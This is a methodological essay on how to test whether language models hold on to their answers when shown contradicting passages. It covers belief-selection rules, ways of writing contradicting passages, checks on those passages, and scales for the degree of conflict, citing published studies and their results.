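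A model that changes its answer has not necessarily learned anything. On PopQA, 69.6% of Llama2-70B's changed answers went from right to wrong, while 70.5% of Vicuna-33B's went from wrong to right. Filtering answers for consistency can therefore raise the proportion of true beliefs for some models and lower it for others.

An earlier check in the same pipeline removes many more questions. A separate model judges whether the background paragraph supports the short answer. For GPT-4, this cut the set from 14,194 questions to 11,776, and the consistency check then cut it to 11,437. For Vicuna-33B, the set fell from 14,219 to 9,177 and then to 7,624. Some of the questions removed at the first step may well involve real beliefs, because a model can know who produced a film and still write a vague paragraph about it.

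### Standing by the answer

For questions that normally require a search, *Accurate but Not Humble* counts an answer as a belief only if the model later stands by it. On BrowseComp, GPT-5 answered 1,223 questions (97%) but stood by only 58 of its answers, which cover under 5% of the questions.

The published counts also allow a rough check on whether the reply "I stand by this" separates memories from guesses. If it does, the answers a model stands by should be right more often than the ones it does not stand by. The table makes this comparison for MoNaCo.

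| Model | Answers given | Stood by | Right, among those it stood by | Right, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 689 | 569 | 54% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 494 | 339 | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 545 | 235 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 648 | 374 | 49% | 30% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 647 | 581 | 30% | 27% |

The check seems informative for four of the models but hardly at all for Nemotron, because the answers Nemotron stood by were barely more accurate than its others. There is therefore little reason to trust its 940 apparent false beliefs on BrowseComp, while GPT-5's 51 are more credible.

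Accuracy is only an indirect test, though, because a model should stick to its false beliefs too. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct and measured the probability each gave to "True". The score was the chance that a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.886 on difficult science questions and 0.667 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TinyLlama scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to give "True" a higher probability for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

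A score of 0.363 means the check is bad at catching errors, but it doesn't settle whether the check can identify a model's beliefs. A model that had absorbed a popular misconception would confirm it confidently, which would lower the score even if the check read the model's beliefs perfectly. But Phalod also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620 when the verification prompt was worded differently, so the score depends partly on the prompt.

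How the follow-up question treats the first answer also matters. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. A follow-up question could therefore make a weak belief look firm if it neutrally asks the model to confirm its answer, or make a firm belief look weak if it expresses doubt.

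The second effect can be very large. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models of that time changed 46% of their answers on average when challenged, though the result depended heavily on how the challenge was worded. A stand-by check phrased as a challenge already applies some of the pressure that the contradicting passage is meant to apply later, so it selects the beliefs most likely to survive the test.

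### The statistical tests in KScope

*KScope*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, looks at the whole distribution of answers. It draws 100 answers from the model, spread over 20 paraphrases of the question, and works out which answers clearly lead the rest. There are five possible statuses:

- **Consistent correct:** one answer leads, and it is right.
- **Consistent wrong:** one answer leads, and it is wrong.
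- **Conflicting correct:** several answers share the lead, and the right one is among them.
- **Conflicting wrong:** several answers share the lead, and all of them are wrong.
- **Absent:** no answer leads, or the model mostly gives invalid replies.

Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, doesn't capture these distinctions. Suppose one model divides its answers 45%, 45% and 10% among three options, and another divides them 60%, 20% and 20%. Both distributions have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, although the first model gives two answers equally often and the second gives one answer three times as often as either of the others.

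The procedure has four steps. Suppose that 100 answers to a three-option question split 55, 30 and 15.

1. An exact binomial test checks whether more than half of the replies are invalid, for example refusals. Here none are. If the test had come out significant, the status would be absent.
2. An exact multinomial test compares the split with uniform guessing, which would give about 33 answers per option. A split of 55, 30 and 15 is far too uneven for that, so the question stays in.
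3. Likelihood-ratio tests compare uniform guessing with each way in which two options could share the lead. The best fit has the first two options ahead of the third, so the third drops out.
4. Another binomial test compares the remaining two. If they were equally likely, a split at least as favourable to the first as 55 to 30 would occur only about 0.5% of the time. The first option therefore leads alone, and the status is consistent correct or consistent wrong, depending on the truth.

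"Consistent" here means only that one answer leads. The model in this example would give some other answer 45% of the time, so it wavers more here than on the wavering questions in the earlier example. Drawing more answers makes the rule looser, because a smaller lead becomes statistically significant. With 1,000 answers, a split of 450, 380 and 170 would also count as consistent. Someone building a contradiction test from these statuses would want to require the leading answer to have a minimum share, say 90%.

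The tests also treat the 100 answers as independent. If the model's answer depends on the wording, answers to the same paraphrase will tend to agree, and the sample will contain less evidence than 100 independent answers would. Reporting the leading answer separately for each paraphrase would show whether this is happening.

*KScope* distinguishes a model that has no information about the answer from one that splits its responses between two answers. The simpler rules mix these up because both models would fail a test for unanimous answers, but the second has something in memory for a passage to support or contradict. The method requires 100 reasoned answers per question. The experiments cover only three-option questions, although the method can group free-form answers by meaning and apply the same tests to the groups.

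### Whether to keep false beliefs

Some of the held answers that the rule lists will be wrong. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* removes them and keeps only facts that the model recalls correctly. This makes sense for open-ended questions, because a guess at a building's architect will rarely be right, so a correct answer is evidence that the model remembers it. A wrong name might be a false memory or a guess. The argument is much weaker for a three-option question, where a blind guess is right a third of the time.

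When a test set includes both true and false beliefs, a model can't succeed on every item by always ignoring the passages or always accepting them. If all the beliefs are true, every contradicting passage is false, and a model that ignores all passages gets a perfect score for resisting misinformation. A model that accepts every passage gets a perfect score for accepting correction if the set contains only false beliefs, each contradicted with the truth.

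Evidence also suggests that false beliefs respond differently to passages. *KScope* gave models passages that supported the right answer and measured which features of a passage were associated with a successful correction. When the model was consistently wrong, the pattern had little in common with the patterns for the other statuses. Carefully shortening the passages produced more corrections for every status except consistent wrong, where naming a credible source and telling the model to prefer the passage to its memory helped more.

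A tester who keeps both kinds should therefore report them separately and compare true and false beliefs that are equally firm. In *Are You Sure?*, models were more likely to abandon an answer when it was wrong. If models also give wrong answers less consistently, a list made with a loose rule will contain more inconsistent answers among its false beliefs than among its true ones. Models would then abandon the false beliefs more often even if truth made no difference.

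To sort answers into true and false, *Accurate but Not Humble* first uses fixed rules to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. If they don't match, GPT-5 checks whether they mean the same thing. Without this second check, a model that answers "USA" when the reference says "United States" would appear to hold a false belief, and the passage written to correct it wouldn't contradict the model's answer.

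### What a strict rule costs

Strict rules for what counts as a belief leave few questions to test with. With GPT-5's 50 level 3 questions, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so only large effects would be detectable. Sets built from false beliefs can be even smaller. On GAIA, another collection of questions that need tools and several steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78 of 127 questions and stood by 32 of its answers, of which only 11 were wrong.

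Asking more questions can increase the sample size but can't correct the selection bias that a strict rule introduces. The rule keeps only the questions a model answers the same way every time, and these are likely to be about well-known facts. If the model adopts the passage's answer on 20% of them, that rate is weak evidence of how it would handle the obscure questions for which people most often need a document. The rule also removes different questions for each model, and may remove half of one model's answers but nine-tenths of another's.

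A tester can avoid a hard cut-off by keeping every question and recording how often the model gives its most common answer. The tester can then plot the rate at which the model gives way to the passages against this frequency, and readers can apply their own threshold. This keeps questions the model answers inconsistently from distorting the results for those it answers consistently, and it shows how much more easily the inconsistent answers change.

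Even that share wouldn't capture everything that makes a belief firm. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They define the stability of a belief *P* as the share of other claims *x* not rejected by the model for which the probability of *P* given *x* stays above a threshold for belief. They estimated these probabilities from the activations of 12 open models. A belief's probability alone explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject.

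Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and had a simulated user disagree with each one three times. The model's support for its first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and the study measured how far support moved in either direction, not whether the answer changed. The user also presented no document. Still, the results give some reason to expect that a contradicting passage may affect one answer more than another, even when the model repeats both equally often.

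## Writing passages that contradict a held answer

For each held answer on the list, the tester needs a passage that supports a different answer. Ideally this passage would differ from the agreeing passage only in its answer, so that any difference in the model's response would come from the contradiction. But the model may also react to other things that change with the answer, such as the grammar, length or amount of detail, or to clues to the old answer that the edit can leave in the passage.

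### Swapping one name for another

Entity substitution takes the least work because nobody has to write new passages. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. If the answer was a name, a date or a number, their software replaced every mention of it in the passage with something else, usually of the same type. In one example, the original passage said the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany" when asked which country it was.

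Swapping the answer in a passage changes only a few words, so length and style stay almost the same, but grammar and sense can suffer. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 passages for each kind of swap. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type from the same collection, it fit grammatically in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the original answers. Graders picked out the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites a finding that damaged grammar can itself lower a model's performance.

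Bad swaps also produce answers that are hard to classify. In one passage, the United States has "1000 sq metres farmers" and 757,900 agricultural workers. Asked how many farmers there are, the model answered 757,900, which is probably the best answer that text allows. But it is neither the original answer nor the new one, so it looks like a mistake.

As a control, testers can swap in another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This swap contradicts nothing, so it shows how much of a contradiction's apparent effect could come from the editing itself. When Longpre and colleagues tried it on questions their model had answered correctly with the original passage, the model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Strict grading explains part of this, because 40% of a small sample of these replies gave the original answer in different words.

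The method is still in use. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, produced 99,094 swapped passages, mainly for training models to follow documents. All 200 passages in a random sample passed automatic checks. The checks test whether the new name is present and the old one is gone, and compare the text and its length with the original. A passage can pass all of them and still make no sense. In one of the project's own examples, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the software also changed the Chicago White Sox to the Amritsar White Sox. That example came from one of the two source collections, and the 200 sampled passages all came from the other.

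Swapping also works only when the software recognises the answer as a name, date or number. Ju and colleagues lost 43% of their 174,640 starting questions, mostly because the answers were descriptions or ordinary nouns. The method couldn't contradict a belief about what caused the grooves on Phobos, for example.

The choice of replacement also affects how often a model adopts it. Longpre and colleagues found that their model adopted the names of people with many Wikipedia page views more often than those of obscure people, at least when the original answer was familiar from training. In *LMEnt* (2025), which relates models' knowledge to their training text, models adopted a false answer more readily if it had rarely appeared alongside the subject in training. These findings are compatible because a famous person can have little to do with the subject. Two passages that differ only in the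 replacement can therefore have different effects, and a tester who picks replacements at random leaves this difference to chance.

### Writing a new passage from the counter-answer

Swapping the answer in a passage leaves in place any other details that point to the old answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence that, after the swap, names London as the capital of the United States but still lists the Washington Monument as one of its landmarks. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." It is hard to say that the model ignored the passage, because half of the sentence supports its answer and the experiment's instructions also told it to use its own knowledge.

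To avoid such clues, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write new passages. For PopQA, they first chose a counter-answer, which was the true answer from the dataset if the held answer was false, and otherwise an answer of the same kind from another question. They put it into a template, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]", and asked ChatGPT to write a short, realistic piece of evidence for the claim, allowing it to make things up.

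Passages with a swapped name and newly written passages led to opposite conclusions about how readily models give up a held answer. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues' T5 models returned to the old answer up to 20% of the time after training on one question collection, and up to 75% after training on another. Xie and colleagues also found that models tended to keep their own answers when the passage had a swapped name, and that larger models did so more. With newly written passages, the same models usually switched to the passage's answer. The table shows how often they kept the held answer when the prompt contained two new passages against it, as a share of the cases in which they chose either the held answer or the counter-answer. These models all date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

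| Model | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

Testing with only swapped names would make these models look resistant to changing their answers, while testing with only new passages for PopQA questions would make them look too easily persuaded. Results on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions are more mixed, especially for the Vicuna models.

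Xie and colleagues attribute the reversal to the greater coherence of the new passages. That is plausible, but the passages also changed in other ways. One new passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It repeats the claim in four of its five sentences, cites an official government website, and ends with an assurance that there is no doubt. A swapped passage has these features only if the original did.

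Length and repetition can affect the result by themselves. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage that agreed with its answer and one that contradicted it, and it chose the counter-answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the contradicting passage down to a bare statement of its answer, that rate fell to 18.8%. Cutting the agreeing passage similarly made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradicting passage made models rely on it more. The comparison between swapped and new passages therefore shows that the writing matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to coherence.

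True and false counter-answers are also hard to compare because their passages use different kinds of supporting details. The passage that credits *The Cardinal* to Otto Preminger can mention the film's real director and cast, which the model may have learned in training. The Néma passage has to use invented details. If models accept the first kind of passage more often, the reason may be the familiar details rather than the truth of the answer.

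### Having an editor model rewrite the passage

A rewrite can keep more of the original than a new passage and remove more clues than a swap, but making a false passage consistent with itself often makes it contradict more facts. In the London sentence, an editor model could replace the Washington Monument with Nelson's Column. The sentence would stay about the same length and fit together, but it would also contradict a second fact the tested model has learned, that Nelson's Column isn't in the United States.

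The editor's instructions determine how much of the passage changes besides the answer. Sun and colleagues give GPT-4o the question, the held answer and the two source passages, and GPT-4o picks a new answer and rewrites the text to support it. In the prompt's worked example, about when the Whitehead torpedo entered service with the US Navy, the sources give 1892 and 1894, and the rewritten passage gives 1752. The rewrite also drops the American manufacturer, adds a purchase from the French Navy, and mentions French help during the War of Independence, which began in 1775.

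Sun and colleagues want this passage to be hard to believe, but their prompt also tells the editor to remove any explanation from the text. If a model rejects the passage, the reason could be the unlikely answer or the missing explanation. A tester who wants to change only the answer could choose the counter-answer in advance and ask for the fewest edits that make the passage support it consistently.

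The editor's own beliefs may also affect what it writes. Sun and colleagues warn that a target model could do better on text from a similar model simply because the writing is familiar. Xie and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the contradicting passages for all eight of their models, including ChatGPT itself. Comparing results from two unrelated editors would show whether the choice of editor matters.

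### Using a real document

Testers can also look for an existing document that contradicts the model's answer, as Sun and colleagues do for their more plausible contradictions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, used six ordinary question-answering collections. They asked a model each question five times without a document and kept any answer that came up at least three times. If that answer conflicted with the document supplied with the question, they used the document as the contradicting passage.

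Real documents avoid the grammatical damage and the invented evidence. Huang and colleagues found that models kept their own answers less often with real documents than with a synthetic collection. But the tester has little control over a real document's length, style or source, and a document about one answer may also mention the other.

This approach also limits which beliefs a tester can contradict. Huang and colleagues treat their documents as correct, so they find a conflict only where the model is wrong and can test only whether it accepts corrections. The model was wrong on 24% of the questions in the HotpotQA collection and 10% in TriviaQA.

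A document can give a different answer without contradicting the model's. Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever two search results lead to different answers, which is explicitly a lower bar than logical contradiction. Their search results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included dates in 2003 and 2011. Sources can disagree like this if they mean different things by "first album". The looser definition suits a study of confusing search results, but a contradiction test needs a passage that rules out the held answer.

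### What the usual checks establish

Xie and colleagues use the same language-inference model that checks their background paragraphs to check whether each contradicting passage supports its counter-answer. They judged 200 cases by hand and found the model 99% accurate. Checking the contradicting passages removed 17% of GPT-4's remaining PopQA questions and half of Vicuna-33B's, even though ChatGPT wrote the passages for both.

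The 99% applies only to whether a passage supports its answer, and a confident assertion can be enough to pass. In one item that passed, the question was whether selfies are more dangerous than plague in modern times, and the model had answered no. The contradicting passage cites unnamed studies for the opposite view, then compares 259 selfie deaths between 2011 and 2017 with 200 million plague deaths in the 14th century, but gives no figure for plague in modern times. A model that still answers no after reading this has not necessarily ignored the evidence.

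Sun and colleagues have two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answer each question from its passage, and keep an item only if both give the expected answer. This removed between 4 and 38 questions for each of the five open models they tested, or at most about 2%. So few may have been removed because the passages were good, but the check is also easy to pass. GPT-4o had written many of the passages it was checking, and the validation prompt covers only whether the passage leads to the given answer and leaves out the held one.

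Annotators then checked 30 random items per model for the OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models, and every item passed. This is reassuring about gross errors, but 30 items is a small sample. If 9.5% of a model's items were faulty, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The annotators checked only whether the passage supported its answer and whether the answer key was right for the task.

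None of these checks would catch the flaw in the Kodimunai pair. A model that has to name the most common occupation from the IT passage will pick the jobs described there, because the passage mentions no others. Its answer then matches the expected one, even though the passage doesn't rule out fishing.

Adding an explanation didn't fix this. Sun and colleagues had an editor model write a longer version that was supposed to explain why the IT answer is correct and the fishing answer is not. The text grew from 22 words to about 140, with new material on education and nearby cities, but it still says only that "a considerable portion" of the population works in these jobs. The counter-answer also combines several fields, so fishing could be the most common single occupation even if those fields together employed more people.

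### Faulty items that look like stubbornness

Xie and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which a model had kept its own answer despite a newly written passage. They traced 34 of them to ambiguous passages, to common-sense questions for which no acceptable contradiction was possible, or to questions that gave away the answer. They give an example of each:

- **An ambiguous passage:** The model held that *The Fly* is a science fiction horror film. The passage calls it a romance, but also describes it as a blend of romance with science fiction and horror.
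- **A common-sense question:** The passage against "snow is white" makes snow black, but explains along the way that ice crystals reflect all colours equally and look white.
- **A question that gives away the answer:** The question asks which sport EuroBasket 1953 plays. The passage adds a cycling competition to the event without removing the basketball.

In all three cases, the passage partly supports the held answer. Xie and colleagues conclude that real stubbornness was even rarer than their figures suggest, which seems right. A model that reads a faulty passage sensibly will often keep its answer, so faulty items are overrepresented among the apparently stubborn cases.

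Suppose 40 of a test's 1,000 items are faulty in this way. The model rightly keeps its answer on all 40, and it also keeps its answer on about 19 (2%) of the 960 sound items. The tester counts all 59 answers as stubborn and reports a rate of 5.9%, about three times the true rate of 2%. Faulty items account for 40 of the 59, or 68%, the same share as 34 out of 50.

A fault rate of only 4% could produce what Xie and colleagues saw. At that rate, a random sample of 30 items would contain no faulty ones 29% of the time. Inspecting the items on which the model kept its answer, as Xie and colleagues did, is more efficient. But the tester should also inspect a similar number of items on which the model changed its answer and apply the same standard to both groups, since removing faulty items from only one would bias the result.

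### A test for strict incompatibility

To test a pair of answers, write each one out as a full sentence that includes the terms of the question. Call the sentence for the held answer *H* and the sentence for the counter-answer *K*. The passage contradicts the held answer if it meets two conditions:

1. *H* and *K* cannot both be true.
2. If everything in the passage is true, then *K* is true.

If both conditions hold, accepting the whole passage means giving up *H*. The usual checks cover only the second condition. To check the first, the tester can try to describe a situation in which both sentences are true. If the tester can, the first condition fails, as it does for many published examples.

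| Question | Held answer | Counter-answer | How both could be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did the US fight in the First World War? | Germany | Taiwan | It fought more than one country |
| What genre is *The Fly*? | Science fiction horror | Romance | The film mixes genres |
| Who produced *The Cardinal*? | Martin Ransohoff | Otto Preminger | The film had two producers |
| Who composed *Orlando finto pazzo*? | Antonio Vivaldi | Yasunori Mitsuda | Each wrote music for a different production |
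| What is the capital of the USA? | Washington D.C. | London | They can't, if a country has one capital |

Vivaldi's opera premiered in 1714, while ChatGPT's passage describes Mitsuda, a composer of video game music, writing for a production in 2019. This makes the example less far-fetched than it looks, but it also means the passage doesn't create the contradiction it was supposed to.

The Germany example shows that the problem goes back to the early work on swapped names. The United States fought more than one country in the war, so a model can accept the passage about Taiwan and still correctly answer "Germany". A tester can often fix an item like this by making the question more specific. Asking which country the United States declared war against on April 6, 1917, for example, would make the two answers much harder to reconcile.

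For Kodimunai, both the counter-answer and the passage need to change. The counter-answer could be just "IT", and the passage could contain the sentence "More residents of Kodimunai work in IT than in any other occupation." Replacing "IT" with "fishing" then gives a passage that agrees with the held answer, with the same length and style and no leftover clues. However, such a short, bare passage may persuade a model less than a normal document would.

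A language-inference model can automate part of the test by checking that the passage supports *K* and comparing the passage with *H*. These models usually give one of three verdicts: the first text supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The passage should pass the comparison with *H* only if the verdict is "contradicts". Sun and colleagues' validation prompt has two verdicts, and its "contradiction" also covers passages that can't answer the question. If that prompt were reused for *H*, the Kodimunai passage would pass.

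Huang and colleagues' check is closer to what a tester needs because it includes the held answer. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus are each given the passage, its answer and the tested model's own answer, and both must find a conflict. On 900 hand-checked items, their judgments matched those of human annotators 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements were over partial conflicts. But a model that compares two different answers may treat them as incompatible simply because they differ, and the tester needs to know whether both could be right. People who check a sample should therefore be asked to look for a situation in which both answers are true, not just to judge whether the answers differ.

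Applying the test strictly will remove many questions, because they can have more than one correct answer. PopQA asks about places of birth, and a person has only one, but it also asks about occupations, genres and screenwriters, and there are often several of these. Explanations are even harder to make contradictory, since an asteroid impact and the gravity of Mars could both have helped to form the grooves on Phobos. The tester can keep such questions by having the passage explicitly deny the held answer. This guarantees a contradiction, but it also puts the held answer in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to repeat it.

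## Setting the degree of conflict

If a model believes that a census took place in 2006, a passage that dates it to 2005 and one that dates it to 1806 contradict that belief equally, but the second is much harder to believe. Researchers vary this degree of conflict to find the point at which a model stops adopting the passage's answer. This requires a scale, and they have used at least seven.

| Scale | What varies | How to set it | How to check it |
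|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical distance | The gap between the held answer and the counter-answer | Multiply the held answer or add to it | Recompute the gap from the finished text |
| Plausibility | How well the claim fits general knowledge and logic | Use a documented rival answer or invent an unlikely one | Independent ratings |
| Added explanation | Whether the passage gives reasons | Add or remove the reasons | Compare with an equally long passage without reasons |
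| Repetition | How often the claim appears | Copy the claim or the passage | Count the copies |
| Share of sentences contradicted | How much of the text is false | Replace sentences one at a time | Look for remaining sentences that support the held answer |
| Wording | The speaker's certainty, source and tone | Put the claim into sentence templates | Confirm that the sentence still asserts the claim |
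| Document format | The type of document | Rewrite the claim as a post, an article or a paper | Compare the claims in each version |

The first two scales describe the claim itself, and the rest describe how the passage supports it. The main difficulty with all of them is that changing one often changes another.

### Numerical distance

For *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues edited the source documents for 1,294 questions. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifted years by up to 100 in either direction, in steps of 20. For names and cities, a language model wrote a slight, a significant and a comical change. Bob Green became "Rob Greene" in the slight version, "Bilgorn Grevalle" in the significant one and "Blob Lawnface" in the comical one.

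Models adopted larger edits less often. The models that did best overall adopted fewer wrong values to begin with, and their adoption rate fell faster as the edits grew. For edits of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the wrong value 30% less often than GPT-4o.

A belief test should measure how far a passage deviates from the model's own answer. Wu and colleagues describe their scale this way, but they plot deviation from the reference answer. The two answers are the same only when the model is right, and GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly closed-book.

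One question is about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o's answer was 20 mg. The table lists some of the doses the editing rule produces.

| Factor applied to the reference | Dose in the document | Distance from the reference | Distance from the held answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 mg | 18 mg | 8 mg |
| 0.8 | 24 mg | 6 mg | 4 mg |
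| 1 (the true passage) | 30 mg | 0 mg | 10 mg |
| 1.2 | 36 mg | 6 mg | 16 mg |
| 1.5 | 45 mg | 15 mg | 25 mg |
| 10 | 300 mg | 270 mg | 280 mg |

Suppose the model believes a dose is 20 mg, the true dose is 30 mg, and two false passages give it as 24 mg and 36 mg. Both false doses are wrong by the same amount, but 36 mg is four times as far from the model's answer as 24 mg is. The 24 mg passage is also closer to the model's answer than the true passage is. If the true dose were 25 mg, multiplying it by 0.8, the factor that produced 24 mg, would give 20 mg, and the passage meant to contradict the model would agree with it.

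The obvious fix is to apply the factors to the held answer instead. For quantities like doses, a ratio usually makes more sense than a difference, so the distance between a held answer *h* and a counter-answer *k* could be |log(*k*/*h*)|, which treats doubling and halving as equal changes. Using ratios can -change how passages rank by degree of conflict. In milligrams, 12 is closer to 20 than 30 is, but by ratio it is further away (a factor of 1.67 against 1.5). The tester also has to check whether an edit has produced the correct answer. Multiplying this model's 20 mg by 1.5 gives 30 mg, the correct dose, so that item belongs with the corrections.

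Distance from the model's own answer may not predict its behaviour better than distance from the reference answer. GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 12 mg or 300 mg, but adopted 45 mg, even though 12 mg was closer to its own answer. Distance from the reference fits all three replies, because 45 mg was the closest to it when measured as a ratio. One question proves very little, but it's a reason to record both distances and see which fits the results better.

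If the reference value is wrong, a larger edit can be more plausible than a smaller one. Another published example gives the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating as 49.45, taken as seconds in the edits. The best skaters take more than 12 minutes. The tenfold edit gives a little over 8 minutes, so the largest edit is the least implausible, and GPT-4o adopted it.

A slight edit to a name may not contradict the original. Changing Simferopol to Sevastopol gives a different city, but changing the tennis player Sandy Gumulya to "Sandra Gumulya" may only give her a longer first name. A comical edit can even reveal the right answer. Without a document, GPT-4o said that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. With a document that gave "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which is correct. Presumably the altered name or the rest of the document revealed the real city. A tester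 who counts only how often the model adopts the document's answer would record this as resistance, although the model abandoned its original answer.

Equal numerical steps needn't be equally hard to believe either. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted year shifts from *ClashEval* into subtle (20 years), mild (40), moderate (60) and blatant (100 or 200). Their example is the 2006 census in Lukhi, Iran. Shifting the date back 40 years gives 1966, when Iran held a national census, while shifting it back 60 gives 1946, a decade before the country's first one. Shifting it forward 100 years gives 2106, which is in the future and can be rejected without knowing anything about Iran. The labels are also inconsistent, since Zhou and colleagues call the 1966 edit moderate in the example but 40-year shifts mild in the results.

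Their main finding is that the effect of distance depends on how often the model answers correctly without a document. They asked each question 32 times this way. When at least 85% of the answers were correct, the model's adoption of the false year fell quickly as the shift grew. When fewer than 30% were correct, the model still adopted the false year more than 70% of the time, even for the most extreme shifts. They grouped questions only by the share of correct answers, so a false belief that the model repeats 32 times counts as "unknown". The finding can't show how distance affects firm false beliefs, but it suggests that averaging over firm and weak beliefs will make a model look less sensitive to distance than it is on facts it reliably gets right.

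### Plausibility

Numerical distance can't order explanations, or most names. Sun and colleagues use plausibility instead, which they define by two criteria: whether a claim fits real-world or common-sense knowledge, and whether it is consistent with basic logic. They compare three conditions:

- **No contradiction:** the passage supports the held answer.
- **High-plausibility contradiction:** the passage supports a rival answer from the source collection, which they treat as plausible because it is documented.
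- **Low-plausibility contradiction:** an editor model has rewritten the text to support an answer that is hard to believe.

If a model holds the asteroid explanation for the grooves on Phobos, the high-plausibility passage gives the gravity explanation, while the low-plausibility passage blames a dance party, held by a witch among tiny aliens. (The editor's instructions forbid anything that looks like science fiction or fantasy, so the editor model doesn't always follow them.)

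The torpedo passage fails on both criteria because it gives the date as 1752, before the United States existed and more than a century before Robert Whitehead built his first torpedo. In the other worked example in the editor's prompt, only the evidence is implausible. The question is whether any missile besides the P-500 Bazalt influenced the design of the Soviet P-700 Granit. The new answer, "yes", is believable, and one of the two original passages already supports it. But the rewritten passage attributes the influence to a missile on an American destroyer that entered service more than a decade after the Granit. An implausible answer may well affect a model differently from an implausible argument for a plausible answer, so a tester should rate the answer and the argument separately.

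When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 gave its own answer in 33.7% of cases with a high-plausibility contradiction and in 71.8% of cases with a low-plausibility one. Lower plausibility probably explains much of this difference, but the editor also had to remove explanations, which could have contributed.

To check the edits, Sun and colleagues have a model rate from 1 to 5 how likely the edited passage is, given real-world knowledge. The prompt includes the two source passages and states that both score 5. This makes it easy to confirm that the edited passage is less plausible, but it doesn't test whether the source passages' scores are right. The source passages contradict each other, so they can't both be very likely. A better check would have the model score all three passages separately, without being given any of the scores.

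### Explanation and repetition

Sun and colleagues also varied the amount of explanation without lowering plausibility. They did this by expanding the high-plausibility passages, as in the long passage for Kodimunai. The table gives the results for five open models under two instructions.

| Model | Followed the passage when told to: plain | With explanation | Kept its own answer when told to: plain | With explanation |
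|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 42.2% | 18.4% | 6.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% | 85.5% | 25.7% | 4.1% |

When the passage included an explanation, four of the five models followed the passage more often, and all five gave their own answer less often in cases where they should have given it. Removing explanations should have the opposite effect, and so should lowering plausibility. The editor's extra instruction therefore probably exaggerates the influence of plausibility, at least where the original passage had reasons to remove; the short Kodimunai passages had almost none.

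As a control for length, Sun and colleagues repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the explained one. When models had to answer from the passage, repetition helped at least as much as the explanation. When they had to ignore it, repetition distracted them less than the explanation did, so the reasons themselves seem to matter in that case. The control can't separate the effect of length from that of repetition, which would take a third version padded to the same length with neutral text about the village.

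Explaining a claim also changes how plausible it seems. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people and 17 language models to rate answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote short arguments for and against each answer. For wrong answers, an argument in favour raised people's average rating by 0.45 to 0.47 points, depending on the question collection, and the models' ratings by 0.82 to 1.03. Adding reasons to a passage will therefore probably raise its rated plausibility. One way to separate explanation from plausibility is to rate the bare claim before anyone writes the passage, then keep that claim fixed while adding the reasons.

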